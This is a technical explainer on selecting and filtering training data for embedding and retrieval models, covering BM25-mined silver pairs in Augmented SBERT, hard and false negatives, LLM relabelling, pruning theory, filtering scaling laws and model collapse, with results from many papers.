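The cross-encoder is far slower than the bi-encoder. To group 10,000 sentences by meaning, a cross-encoder based on BERT has to process almost 50 million pairs, which takes about 65 hours. A bi-encoder processes each sentence once and compares the resulting vectors, which takes about 5 seconds.

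But the bi-encoder has a harder task, because it must fit everything that might matter about a sentence into one vector without seeing the other sentence. It therefore needs more training examples. After training on 10,000 labelled question pairs from Quora, the cross-encoder had an F1 score of 81.2 out of 100 and the bi-encoder had 74.7.

Augmented SBERT scores sentence pairs with a slow cross-encoder and uses them to train a fast bi-encoder, so the scoring happens only once, before the bi-encoder is put into use.

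### Why random pairs fail

Randomly paired sentences are so rarely related that even a huge sample contains few similar pairs. If a collection has 20,000 questions and each has exactly one duplicate, a million random pairs would contain about 50 duplicates. Nearly all the pairs labeled by the cross-encoder would be unrelated, and the bi-encoder's training data would gain hardly any new examples of sentences with the same meaning.

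Adding random silver pairs can make the bi-encoder worse. On a Spanish test of sentence similarity, the correlation between its scores and human ratings fell from 72.1 out of 100 without silver data to 62.1 with 911,072 random silver pairs.

### The BM25 formula

BM25 scores a candidate sentence d against a query sentence q by adding up one term for each word w in the query:

score(q, d) = sum over w of: IDF(w) × f × (k₁ + 1) / [ f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |d| / L) ]

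IDF(w) = log( 1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) )

- f is the number of times the word occurs in d. A word that doesn't occur there adds nothing.
- IDF, the inverse document frequency, gives more weight to rare words. N is the number of sentences in the collection, and n is the number that contain the word.
- k₁ limits the effect of repetition. With k₁ = 1.2 and a sentence of average length, one occurrence multiplies the IDF by 1, two by 1.38 and three by 1.57. The multiplier can never exceed 2.2.
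- b sets the penalty for length. |d| is the number of words in d, and L is the average for the collection. With b = 0.75, a word in a sentence twice the average length counts 0.71 times as much as in an average one.

*Remining Hard Negatives for Generative Pseudo Labeled Domain Adaptation* (Yuksel, Rau and Kamps, 2025) uses these values of k₁ and b with Elasticsearch, the search software that Thakur and colleagues also used.

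Suppose the collection contains three questions:

- A: How do I cook broccoli?
- B: How do I steam fresh broccoli in a microwave?
- C: How do I learn Spanish?

With A as the query, "how", "do" and "I" each have an IDF of log(1 + 0.5/3.5) = 0.134, because they occur in all three questions. "Broccoli" occurs in two, so its IDF is log(1 + 1.5/2.5) = 0.470. The questions average 6.33 words. The rest of the formula comes to 0.85 for each matching word in B, which has nine words, and 1.09 for each in C, which has five.

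score of B = 0.85 × (3 × 0.134 + 0.470) = 0.74

score of C = 1.09 × (3 × 0.134) = 0.44

BM25 ranks B first because B shares the rarer word. Rouge-L would rank C first, with an F-score of 0.60 compared with 0.57 for B, because it gives every word the same weight and B is longer.

BM25 favors rare words much more strongly in a large collection. If 30,000 of 100,000 questions contain "how" and 20 contain "broccoli", the IDFs are 1.2 and 8.5, so "broccoli" counts about seven times as much as "how".

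BM25 ignores word order and meaning. "Best ways of preparing green vegetables" shares no words with A, so it scores 0.

### From an index to silver pairs

The procedure has five steps:

1. Train the cross-encoder on the gold pairs.
2. Put every unique sentence from those pairs into a search index, which lists the sentences that contain each word.
3. Use each sentence in turn as a query and retrieve the k sentences with the highest BM25 scores.
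4. Have the cross-encoder label each of these pairs.
5. Train the bi-encoder on the gold and silver pairs together.

With 10,000 sentences and k = 3, the cross-encoder has at most 30,000 pairs to label instead of almost 50 million. The index also makes retrieval fast, because the program scores only the sentences that share a word with the query.

The cross-encoder, not BM25, determines whether the sentences in a pair mean the same thing. BM25 would probably pair "Is 91 prime?" with "Is 97 prime?", and the cross-encoder would then have to label them as different questions. Such pairs are useful because a bi-encoder can easily confuse them.

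A small k gives mostly similar pairs, and a larger k adds more dissimilar pairs. Thakur and colleagues tried six values from 3 to 18 and found little difference between them. On Quora, F1 was 79.0 with k = 3 and 77.8 with k = 18. For BM25, they report the score from whichever of the six values did best on the test set, which slightly inflates the results.

### Matching the gold distribution

Density matching is the alternative of thinning out a labelled random sample until it resembles the gold data. For tasks with a continuous similarity score s, Thakur and colleagues estimate how common each score is in the gold data, F_gold(s), and in the random silver data, F_silver(s). They keep a pair with probability

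Q(s) = 1, if F_gold(s) ≥ F_silver(s)

Q(s) = F_gold(s) / F_silver(s), otherwise

The rule discards some of the pairs whose scores are too common in the silver data and keeps every pair whose score is too rare. The following example uses invented proportions and only three levels of similarity.

| Similarity | Gold pairs | Random pairs | Chance of keeping | Share of kept pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
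| Low | 30% | 90% | 1/3 | 75% |
| Middling | 50% | 9% | 1 | 22.5% |
| High | 20% | 1% | 1 | 2.5% |

The kept pairs are closer to the gold mix than the random ones were, but three quarters are still dissimilar. The rule can increase the share of rare scores only by removing other pairs. Matching the gold data exactly would require dividing every F_gold(s) / F_silver(s) by the largest ratio, which is 20 in this example. That would keep only 5% of the random pairs.

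Quora's labels are only "duplicate" or "not duplicate", so the researchers used a simpler method. They kept every pair that the cross-encoder labelled a duplicate and sampled non-duplicates until the ratio matched the gold data.

### Results on Quora and four other tests

Thakur and colleagues also tried semantic search, using a bi-encoder trained on the gold pairs to embed the sentences and retrieve each one's nearest neighbours. This method could find sentences with similar meanings but no words in common. The table shows F1 scores for bi-encoders trained on 10,000 gold pairs from Quora plus different silver sets. The researchers used the development set to choose between training runs and to set the cut-off for calling two questions duplicates.

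| Silver pairs | Number | Test F1 | Development F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 74.7 | 76.7 |
| Random | 1,000,000 | 73.4 | 73.4 |
| Density-matched | 50,147 | 79.3 | 80.0 |
| BM25 | 28,014 | 79.0 | 77.7 |
| Semantic search | 47,055 | 77.2 | 79.3 |
| BM25 and semantic search | 75,067 | 72.5 | 79.8 |

On the test set, BM25 closed about two thirds of the gap between the bi-encoder and the cross-encoder. Its score differed from that of density matching by 0.3 points, which is less than the standard deviation of about 0.5 between repeated runs.

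Thakur and colleagues attribute the results to the distribution of similarity scores. On the Spanish data, random sampling produced almost entirely low scores. BM25 produced a distribution much closer to the gold one, with a larger share of highly similar pairs than any other method, although low scores were still too common.

They suggest that combining BM25 with semantic search did badly because it brought together many dissimilar pairs from both. This doesn't fully explain the drop to 72.5 on Quora, because the combined set's share of dissimilar pairs must lie between the shares in the two separate sets, and each of those had improved the model by itself. The combined set also did very well on the development data (79.8) and gave the best result of all on the Spanish test (76.2). The low Quora score may therefore reflect something particular to that test set or the chosen cut-off, so it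 is weak evidence against combining the methods.

Semantic search also did better than BM25 on the development set. The evidence against random pairs is stronger than the evidence for choosing BM25 over semantic search.

BM25 improved the test score on all five tasks, by between 0.9 and 4.9 points. The largest gain was on a set of arguments about topics such as cloning and gun control, where the bi-encoder's correlation with human ratings rose from 63.8 to 68.6. The cross-encoder that supplied the silver labels scored only 66.5, so a trained model can sometimes do better than the model that labeled its training data.

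BM25's clearest advantage is efficiency. It needed the fewest silver pairs on every task. On the Spanish data, it used 3,964 pairs and scored 75.1, while density matching kept 230,364 and scored 74.7. BM25 also doesn't require training an extra bi-encoder first, as semantic search does.

### Transfer to a new subject

A cross-encoder can also label pairs from a subject that has no labeled pairs. Thakur and colleagues trained a cross-encoder on duplicate questions from one website, used it to label question pairs from another, and then trained a bi-encoder on those silver labels.

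The table compares this bi-encoder with one trained only on the first website and one trained on human labels from the second. The score measures how many duplicates a model finds while wrongly flagging at most 5% of the other pairs. Sprint is a telephone company's help site, and AskUbuntu and SuperUser are forums for computer questions.

| Transfer | First site only | Silver labels | Human labels |
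|---|---|---|---|
| Quora to Sprint | 0.505 | 0.875 | 0.869 |
| Quora to SuperUser | 0.504 | 0.645 | 0.802 |
| Quora to AskUbuntu | 0.501 | 0.602 | 0.715 |
| Sprint to SuperUser | 0.660 | 0.769 | 0.802 |
| Sprint to Quora | 0.496 | 0.495 | 0.504 |

The largest gain was 37 points, from Quora to Sprint. Thakur and colleagues suggest that the method works best from a broad site to a narrow one, because the Quora questions used to train the cross-encoder cover many subjects, including technical ones.

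The size of that gain is uncertain. On Sprint's development data, the same transfer raised the score from 0.524 to only 0.675. The researchers also list 0.875 on this transfer for an older system, a Bi-LSTM. But the Bi-LSTM's scores go as low as 0.05 on other transfers, while the bi-encoder's never fall below 0.49, which suggests that the two systems were scored on different scales.

These experiments also tested only the labelling, not BM25. The pairs came from each site's existing training set, which for Sprint and the two forums had one known duplicate for every 100 random pairs. Human labels had therefore determined which pairs were included before the cross-encoder relabelled them. A developer working on a truly new subject would first have to find possible duplicates with BM25 or another search method.

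### Near neighbours as hard negatives

Search models are often bi-encoders too. A typical training example has a query, a passage that answers it (the positive) and several that supposedly don't (the negatives). A common loss has the same form as CLIP's. It gives each passage a probability of being the right answer, proportional to exp(s/τ), where s is the passage's similarity to the query and τ is a small number called the temperature. CLIP's factor of 100 corresponds to a τ of 0.01. Training pushes each negative away from the query with a force proportional to that negative's probability.

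Suppose the positive has a similarity of 0.80, τ is 0.05 and there is one negative.

| Negative | Similarity | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Random passage | 0.10 | below 0.0001% |
| Passage on the same subject that doesn't answer the query | 0.75 | 27% |
| Correct answer that nobody labelled | 0.82 | 60% |

The model learns almost nothing from the random passage, as with the unrelated captions in CLIP's training. The passage on the same subject is a hard negative, which the model can reject only by learning what makes an answer correct. The unlabelled correct answer, called a false negative, has the strongest effect on training, but it trains the model to reject a correct answer.

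In Augmented SBERT, a correct match among a sentence's nearest neighbours does no harm, because the cross-encoder should label the pair as similar. The usual way of training search models has no such labelling step and treats every retrieved passage without a human label as irrelevant.

Early results nevertheless favoured harder negatives. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) compares results on MS MARCO, a large set of web queries and passages. Each query scores 1 divided by the rank of the first correct passage, or 0 if the top ten contain none, and the scores are averaged. Using other queries' correct passages as negatives gave 0.261, and adding hard negatives from BM25 gave 0.299. ANCE, which repeatedly searches for new negatives with the model being trained, reached 0.330.

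Better search also finds more unlabelled answers. In MS MARCO, people usually label only one or two correct passages per query, though many others may answer it. Wischounig and colleagues cite an estimate from RocketQA, a 2021 search-training method, that 70% of the top-ranked unlabelled passages are correct.

BM25's negatives can be worse than random ones when they include correct answers that aren't labelled as correct. In *WebFAQ 2.0*, Dinzinger, Topi and colleagues (2026) collected 198 million questions and answers from websites. For a sample of questions, they retrieved 200 candidate answers with BM25 and ranked them with a cross-encoder. A model trained with the top four as negatives scored 23.8 out of 100 on the English part of MIRACL, a multilingual search test, compared with 37.2 for a model trained with random negatives.

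Dinzinger and colleagues attribute this to the many correct answers among the mined negatives. Their collection probably makes the problem worse, because many websites answer the same questions. The researchers had also stopped removing near-duplicate questions within a site because they found it hard to choose a similarity threshold. An answer to one version of a question could then become a negative for another.

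*NV-Retriever* (Moreira, Osmulski and colleagues, 2024) also reports its worst results with BM25 negatives and its second worst with random ones. Negatives found with large embedding models worked best. The experiments started from a model that had already learned to match related texts on a huge web collection. Such a model may have little left to learn from passages that merely share words with the query, which could explain why these results differ from the earlier gains on MS MARCO.

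### The 95% rule

An easy way to avoid false negatives is to skip the first few results, for example by taking only ranks 6 to 15. But this discards useful hard negatives when the first few results are wrong answers, and it keeps false negatives when a query has many right answers. A fixed similarity limit of 0.70 may suit a query whose known answer scores 0.80, but if the known answer scores 0.50, the limit lets through candidates that score higher than the answer itself.

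Moreira and colleagues set the limit separately for each query:

highest score allowed for a negative = 0.95 × score of the positive

The limit is 95% of the positive's score, which Moreira and colleagues found worked best of the settings they tried. If the positive scores 0.80, the limit is 0.76, so the rule removes a passage that scores 0.78 and keeps one that scores 0.74. If the positive scores 0.50, the limit is 0.475.

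The rule works only for positive scores. Some cross-encoders give negative scores, and if the positive scores −2, 95% of that is −1.9, which is higher than the positive's own score. Subtracting a fixed margin, which Moreira and colleagues also tested, avoids this problem.

Even with suitable scores, the rule depends on which passage people happened to label. If that passage is badly written and scores 0.60, the rule drops every passage that scores 0.57 or higher, including wrong answers that would make good hard negatives. If it scores 0.90, another correct answer that scores 0.80 remains as a negative.

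Developers have adopted the rule widely because it adds almost no computing time. *NV-Embed* (2024) uses it to train a general embedding model. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (Moreira, Ak and colleagues, 2026) applies it to images of document pages, and the paper's largest model ranked first on the ViDoRe V3 document search test in February 2026.

### Relabelling by language models

A language model can check whether a passage labelled as a negative actually answers the query. *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance* (Thakur, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this check to most of a training set of 680,000 queries. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, compared each query's negatives with its labelled answer and flagged any that also seemed correct. The stronger GPT-4o then checked the queries with flagged passages.

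GPT-4o found at least one false negative for 326,301 of the 485,823 MS MARCO queries, or 67%, although the paper's text gives 56%. In SciDocsRR, a set of scientific papers, the share was about 3%.

The researchers tried removing every query with a false negative, removing only the false negatives, and relabelling them as positives. Relabelling worked best. Removing the queries discarded about half of the training set but lowered the average score by only 0.002, which suggests that those examples contributed very little in their original form.

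Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ARHN*, use a language model with downloadable weights, Qwen3-32B, and ask it to find evidence before it judges:

1. For each passage, the model copies out a short extract that helps to answer the query, or reports that there is none.
2. It ranks the extracts by how directly they answer the query.
3. A negative becomes a positive if its extract ranks above that of the labelled answer. If its extract ranks lower, the passage is dropped. A passage with no extract stays as a negative.

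The table compares these methods on BEIR, a collection of search tests on subjects from medicine to finance. The score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages rank near the top of the first ten results. All results are for the same small model, E5-base. The last column covers the seven tests whose data had no counterpart in training.

| Treatment of the negatives | 16 tests | 7 unfamiliar tests |
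|---|---|---|
| None | 0.508 | 0.425 |
| 95% rule | 0.511 | 0.431 |
| GPT-4o: remove the whole query | 0.506 | 0.423 |
| GPT-4o: remove false negatives | 0.511 | 0.431 |
| GPT-4o: relabel false negatives | 0.515 | 0.445 |
| Qwen3-32B: relabel or drop by extract | 0.521 | 0.446 |

The gains are modest on average but larger on unfamiliar tests, where relabelling by GPT-4o added 2.0 points out of 100 and the 95% rule added 0.6.

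Choi and colleagues conclude that relabelling and dropping passages work better together than separately, but their scores for relabelling alone are doubtful. On all 16 tests, these scores are identical to those that Thakur, Zhang and colleagues reported for a different method, which removed the false negatives flagged by GPT-4o-mini. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so the scores may have been copied by mistake.

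Using a weak language model as the judge can make the data worse. With Qwen3-8B, the average fell to 0.501, below the score with no treatment. Of every ten negatives, the 8B model relabeled 3.1 as positives and dropped 3.9, leaving three, while the 32B model relabeled 1.6 and dropped 2.2. A developer who can run only a small judge may do better with the 95% rule.

Even the stronger judges often disagreed with people. Cohen's kappa was 0.39 for GPT-4o on 670 query-negative pairs and 0.37 for Qwen3-32B on a different set of 500. For a query about whether *Latin Mass Magazine* or *Saveur* is a food magazine, GPT-4o accepted a passage about *Food & Wine*. In another case, the human label was wrong. The query was about when the top professional ice hockey league began, and the labelled answers included a passage about a team founded in 1997, while the correct year, 1917, was in the supposed negative.

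### Learning from score differences

Developers can also keep a doubtful negative without telling the model that it is wrong. A method called MarginMSE uses a cross-encoder's scores, t, to set the target for the bi-encoder's scores, s, with ⁺ marking the positive and ⁻ the negative:

loss = [ (s⁺ − s⁻) − (t⁺ − t⁻) ]²

If the cross-encoder scores the labelled answer at 9.1 and an unlabelled correct answer at 9.0, the target difference is only 0.1, so training doesn't push the unlabelled answer far away. If it scores a wrong answer at 2.0, the target difference is 7.1. As in Augmented SBERT, the bi-encoder learns from silver scores instead of an assumption that all the neighbours are wrong.

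Dinzinger and colleagues tried both approaches on their mined answers. Filtering out answers with very high or very low cross-encoder scores helped, but random negatives were still more reliable. MarginMSE worked better than the usual loss in most languages other than English, but worse in English.

Yuksel and colleagues use MarginMSE with generated queries. They build on GPL, in which a model writes a query for each document in a new collection, a search model finds hard negatives, and a cross-encoder scores them. On 14 BEIR tests, GPL raised the average score from 41.8 to 46.4 out of 100.

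GPL normally finds its negatives once, before training. Yuksel and colleagues searched again every 30,000 training steps with the partly trained model, which raised the average score to 47.7 and improved results on 13 of the 14 tests. The score fell only on ArguAna, a test of finding counterarguments, from 48.3 to 46.4. Each new search takes time because the model has to embed the whole collection again.

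### Mixing kinds of negatives

A model trained only on near misses may fail to learn broader differences between subjects. In *Fantastic (small) Retrievers and How to Train Them* (2025), Takehi, Clavié and colleagues therefore mixed negatives from three sources. They used an embedding model to find close matches below the 95% limit, then added 35% from BM25 and 30% at random.

BM25 supplies passages that an embedding model could overlook, ones that share words with the query but may have a different meaning. Random passages are easy, but they are rarely false negatives. Fine-tuning raised the search score of the researchers' smallest model from 0.523 to 0.556. They didn't compare this mix with others, so the proportions are only a reasonable starting point.

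### Negatives written by language models

A language model can write hard negatives directly, without searching a collection. In *Don't Retrieve, Generate*, Sinha (2025) took 10,000 examples from MS MARCO and asked four language models to write, for each query, five passages that looked relevant but didn't answer it. Sinha then trained DistilBERT on different sets of negatives and tested it on ten BEIR datasets.

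| Source of negatives | Average nDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| Cross-encoder mining | 0.366 |
| BM25 | 0.359 |
| BM25 and all four language models | 0.343 |
| All four language models | 0.292 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 0.290 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 0.282 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.247 |

The generated negatives did much worse than those from BM25, and adding them to BM25's lowered the score. The larger Qwen model was only slightly better than the smaller one. (The fourth model, Phi-4, is listed at 0.314, but most of its individual scores are identical to those for Phi-4 combined with BM25, so one of the two rows may be wrong.)

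Sinha found that the embeddings of most generated passages had similarities near 1 with those of the query and the correct answer. Some may have answered the query despite the instructions. The mined negatives covered a much wider range of similarity, from near misses to loosely related passages.

The "cross-encoder" in this experiment ranked passages by cosine similarity, so it seems to have worked as a bi-encoder. This doesn't affect the comparison with BM25. Nobody filtered the generated passages. A 95% limit or a check by a second model would probably have removed some of the false negatives.

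Better prompts might also help. In *Negative Matters*, Pan, Duan and colleagues have a language model write negatives at several levels of similarity to the correct answer, which addresses the narrow range that Sinha observed.

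## What filtering gains and costs: noise, diversity and quantity

Each of the four heuristics measures something different, so each leaves a different kind of error in the data.

| Heuristic | What it scores | What it rewards | Errors it leaves | What developers must compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity (WANLI) | One unlabelled example | Predictions that changed during training | Wrong labels | A training run on labelled data, then a prediction from every saved copy |
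| Rouge-L (Self-Instruct) | A new instruction against the pool | New wording | Wrong answers, and repeats in other words | A table of word matches for each pair of instructions |
| CLIP | An image with its text | A recognisable main subject | Wrong counts, positions and details | One vector per image and one per text |
| BM25 (Augmented SBERT) | A pair of sentences | Shared rare words | Wrong silver labels, and missed paraphrases | A search index, then a cross-encoder's label for each chosen pair |

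Two heuristics can lead to opposite decisions about the same text. "How do I boil an egg?" and "How do I boil an egg quickly?" have a Rouge-L score of 0.92, so Self-Instruct would drop the second question, while BM25 would select the two as a pair. The second question adds little in Self-Instruct, where each instruction is a training example, but Augmented SBERT trains on the pair, and the model has to learn whether "quickly" changes the question. Removing near-duplicates from a collection before running BM25 would delete many of the pairs that BM25 is meant to find.

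Selecting ambiguous images can raise the proportion of wrong labels, while selecting by CLIP score favours typical pictures. A tulip labelled "rose" and a rose bush half hidden by a fence may both be ambiguous to a classifier, and a strict CLIP threshold may remove both. One way to combine the two filters is to set a low CLIP threshold that removes only the tulip, then choose the most ambiguous of the remaining images. The order matters if the ambiguity filter keeps a fixed share of images, because running it first would fill some of that share with mislabelled images that the CLIP filter then removes.

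### Quality, diversity and the test set

Havrilla and colleagues conclude that quality matters most in-distribution and diversity matters most out-of-distribution. They base this partly on experiments that traded one for the other. One was by Fan and colleagues (2023), who generated several versions of ImageNet with text-to-image models. The versions whose images a classifier recognised most easily were also the least varied. Models trained on them did well on ImageNet, but on pictures from other sources they did worse than models trained on the more varied versions.

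Bukharin and Zhao (2024) chose instructions by a weighted score:

α × quality + (1 − α) × diversity

A high α gave better average results on AlpacaEval, but a low α gave better results on its hardest instructions. Chen and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT rate Alpaca's 52,000 examples and kept the 9,000 with the highest ratings. GPT-4 preferred the answers of the model trained on the smaller set, but that model was worse at writing code, probably because the filter had removed too many coding examples.

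Task diversity seems to matter more than the number of examples per task. In experiments with Super-NaturalInstructions, adding new kinds of task improved performance on unfamiliar ones, but going beyond 64 examples per task made little or no difference. However, Dong and colleagues (2024) found that mixing subjects helped when there was little data but much less when there was plenty.

The conclusion about quality is partly true by definition, because Havrilla and colleagues define quality as how well the data fits a target task, and such data should help on tests drawn from that task. The conclusion about diversity is more informative. Jung and colleagues' 2025 results with G-Vendi support it for fine-tuning, but the 2026 pretraining experiments by Niklaus and colleagues support it only weakly.

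Quality and diversity don't always conflict. In *From Noise to Clarity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) scored real and generated examples for both when training classifiers to recognise what a user wants. Their filter reduced the amount of data and improved the classifiers.

### When to keep hard or easy examples

Theories of data selection use very simple models, for which researchers can calculate the test error exactly. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, studied a perceptron, a classifier that multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the results and outputs the sign of the total. A fixed set of weights T, called the teacher, gives each random input x its correct label y. The researchers briefly train a student to get rough weights J, and compute each example's margin:

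margin = y × (J · x)

An example with a large margin is easy, and one with a small or negative margin is hard. They then train a new student on a fraction of the examples.

When there are few examples per weight, keeping the easy ones gives the lowest error, and keeping the hard ones is worse than selecting at random. When there are many, keeping the hard ones is best. This is partly because an easy example points roughly in the teacher's direction, so even a few show approximately where the boundary between the classes lies. Hard examples lie close to the boundary. A few of them leave the teacher's direction very uncertain, but many determine it precisely. Sorscher and colleagues found the same switch when they trained a ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

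With random examples, the perceptron's error falls in inverse proportion to their number. If developers start with a bigger pool and keep a smaller share of it each time, the error can fall exponentially with the number of examples kept, but only if the ranking is perfect. If the student that ranks the examples is 10 degrees away from the teacher, keeping less than 24% of a large pool brings no further improvement, and at 20 degrees the limit is 46%. Two perceptrons 10 degrees apart disagree on 10/180 of random inputs, or 5.6%, so even a scoring model that classifies 94% of inputs correctly is not accurate enough to justify keeping only the hardest tenth.

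Every label in this theory is correct, which is rarely true of generated data. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, therefore use three sets of weights: one for the true labels, one for a generator that supplies the training labels, and one for the scoring model. The main assumptions are that there are two classes, the inputs are random, the trained model is linear, and the scoring model is almost perfect. For a fixed share of a very large dataset, they prove that:

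- if the generator is also almost perfect, keeping the hardest examples gives the lowest error;
- if the generator makes mistakes, keeping the easiest examples does.

The second result holds even when the scoring model ignores the labels. A generator whose decision boundary is slightly tilted mislabels only the inputs between its boundary and the true one, and most of these are hard. Keeping only the easy examples therefore removes many wrong labels without checking any of them.

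Dohmatob and colleagues also used simulations to test whether discarding data helps. They compared keeping the hardest examples with keeping a random selection, for small and large datasets and for strong and weak generators. In three of the four cases, training on everything gave the lowest error. Keeping a small set of hard examples gave the lowest error only when the dataset was large and the generator was strong.

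An ImageNet experiment in which a classifier both labelled images and chose which to keep gave a similar result. Easy examples made better training data when the classifier had learned from 160,000 images, and hard examples did when it had learned from 1.2 million. This fits Lago and colleagues' finding that examples with high correctness are a good first choice when a language model supplies the labels. It also fits the failure of small, purely ambiguous subsets of WinoGrande.

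Dohmatob and colleagues are less convincing when they apply the theory to mathematical reasoning. They cite a model that scored 56.7% on AIME 2024 after training on 1,000 carefully chosen problems, compared with 53.3% after training on the full pool of 59,000. The test has 30 questions, so the difference is one question. They also report that more data is better on the hardest AIME questions. Training on a million examples gave the best score, 64.9%, but training on 114,000 examples from a different source gave a lower score (47.9%) than training on 10,000 (52.1%), so the source must also have mattered. They attribute both patterns to how strong the generator is on each kind of question, but they don't measure that strength independently.

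The theory also has nothing to say about near-duplicates, because random inputs with many dimensions are almost never alike.

### How strict to be

A strict filter leaves less data, so a long training run has to repeat it more often. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) measured the effect on 128 million image-text pairs from the web. A CLIP score threshold of 0.28 kept about 10% of them. After training on 128 million pairs, counting repeats, the model trained on filtered data scored 7.5 points higher on average across 18 tests. After about 450 million, the model trained on unfiltered data scored higher. By then, training had used each filtered pair about 35 times and each unfiltered pair three or four times.

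The paper models error after n examples as

error = a × n^b + d

where b is negative, and a value closer to zero means that further examples help less. Each repetition weakens b:

b after k repetitions = b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

τ is the number of repetitions that halves b. With a τ of 5, a pair's b falls to a quarter of its original value after 10 repetitions. A new but mediocre pair can then be more useful than an excellent one that has been repeated many times. In line with this, keeping the top 10–20% of pairs by CLIP score worked best in the shortest runs, and keeping the top 40% worked best in the longest.

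Repetition may not be the only reason to loosen a filter. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports the same pattern for language models trained on each text only once. The best share of the data to keep rose from 3% in small training runs to 30% in runs with a thousand times as much computation. The paper suggests that larger models can learn from noisier text. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found no clear trend in a similar experiment and attributes the disagreement to extrapolation in the other paper. The pattern is therefore better established for repeated data.

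*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared 670 million tokens of raw web text with five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of it. A model with 15 million parameters did better on most of the filtered versions than on the raw text, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the raw text than on any filtered version, judged by how well they predicted three collections of cleaner text. Adding documents with their words in random order also improved larger models, perhaps because related words still appeared in the same document.

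Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their web collection would work better than filtering it only at around 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times as many as in the largest training run they cite.

Their result may not apply to generated data, because they distinguish useless text from false text. A large model can learn to treat scrambled words as a separate kind of document, but it will also learn that Copenhagen is the capital of France if it reads that often enough. In the web text they checked, documents that supported the correct answer to a test question outnumbered those that contradicted it by more than ten to one. Errors in generated data are usually false statements, written in fluent sentences on the right subject. Khan and Misri found plausible, consistent errors more harmful than random ones.

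Generated data also differs in that developers can make more of it. If a filter keeps 10% of the candidates, developers have to generate ten candidates for each example they keep, but they don't have to train on the same example 35 times. This works until the generator starts producing repeats.

### Filters compared with random selection

Researchers can test whether a score is useful by training one model on the examples it selects and another on the same number chosen at random. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 2 7B in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*. They used each method to select 10,000 instructions for each of seven tests, first from a pool of 200,000 and then from one of 5.8 million. The table shows each method's average test score.

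| Method | What it selects | 200,000 | 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any example | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Balanced random | Equal numbers from each source | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Top perplexity | The least predictable text | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| Middle perplexity | Moderately predictable text | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| IFD | Answers that the question makes little easier to predict | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| LESS | Gradients similar to those of target examples | 44.2 | – |
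| NV-Embed | Embeddings similar to those of target examples | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| GTR | The same, with an older embedding model | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| RDS+ | Similarity to target examples inside the trained model | 46.4 | 50.5 |

The three methods that score predictability or difficulty did worse than either kind of random selection, and their results got worse with the larger pool. Choosing 10,000 examples keeps 5% of a pool of 200,000 but only 0.17% of a pool of 5.8 million, and in a huge pool, examples often get the most extreme scores because something is wrong with them.

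The last four methods had the advantage of a few dozen to a few hundred examples of the task they were selecting for, so much of their success may come from matching the test. A developer who doesn't know how people will use a model has no such examples. When Ivison and colleagues chose a single set for all seven tests, RDS+ also beat random selection, by about two points with hundreds of thousands of examples or more.

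The averages combine very different results on individual tests. With the smaller pool, IFD had the highest score of any method on AlpacaEval (45.9) but the lowest on SQuAD, a reading test (57.9, compared with 83.5 for random selection). Each figure comes from one training run, except those for random selection, which average three.

On ImageNet, Sorscher and colleagues found that most of the difficulty scores they tested beat random selection, but only a few matched the full dataset with about 80% of the images. All the scores made the classes less balanced, which lowered accuracy until the researchers added a partial quota for each class. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that such scores are generally unsuitable for keeping 30% or less of a dataset.

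Mixing in random examples is an easy safeguard. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) compared sets of only top-scoring examples with sets that were half top-scoring and half random. The mixed sets did better in three of five instruction-tuning experiments. This is weak evidence for mixing, but it suggests that the lower half of a ranking often contains useful examples.

The founding experiments for WANLI and Self-Instruct lack this comparison, and Augmented SBERT's test on Quora used far more random pairs than BM25 pairs.

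### Training repeatedly on model output

When a model repeatedly trains on its own output and generates new data, small losses can build up, which is called model collapse. A simple example is to draw 100 numbers from a normal distribution, calculate their mean and variance, draw 100 new numbers from a normal distribution with that mean and variance, and repeat. If we calculate the variance as the average squared distance from the sample mean, it shrinks by 1% per round on average, so about 37% is left after 100 rounds.

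Keeping the original data and all later output in the training set largely prevents this. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, cite a proof that the expected variance then settles at a fixed share of the original:

share = sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

With n = 100 new examples per round, the share is 98.4%.

A filter can undo this protection. Qiao and colleagues prove that if every round keeps only the examples closest to a fixed ideal, the variance falls towards zero even when the original data stays in the set. For example, keeping only the middle half of a normal distribution cuts the variance to 14% of its original value. The proof assumes a single ideal and normally distributed data. A CLIP filter that favours typical images could have a similar effect within a class.

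Qiao and colleagues also trained image generators for 10 rounds. In each round, a filter compared the generated images with a small reference set of real ones and kept one in four. The reference set contained too many images of some classes and too few of others. The table shows the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much generated images differ from real ones, so lower is better.

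| Images kept | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 106 | 95 | 96 |
| Closest to the centres of groups of generated images | 102 | 89 | 87 |
| Closest to the average reference image | 116 | 111 | 87 |
| Best match to the spread of the reference images | 115 | 131 | 92 |
| Chosen with ten reference sets | 71 | 65 | 69 |

The two filters that relied on one skewed reference set did worse than random selection on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which contain many kinds of object, but helped on CelebA, which contains only faces. When the reference sets were representative, filtering slowed the decline. The best method combined scores from ten parties with different reference sets, without pooling their images.

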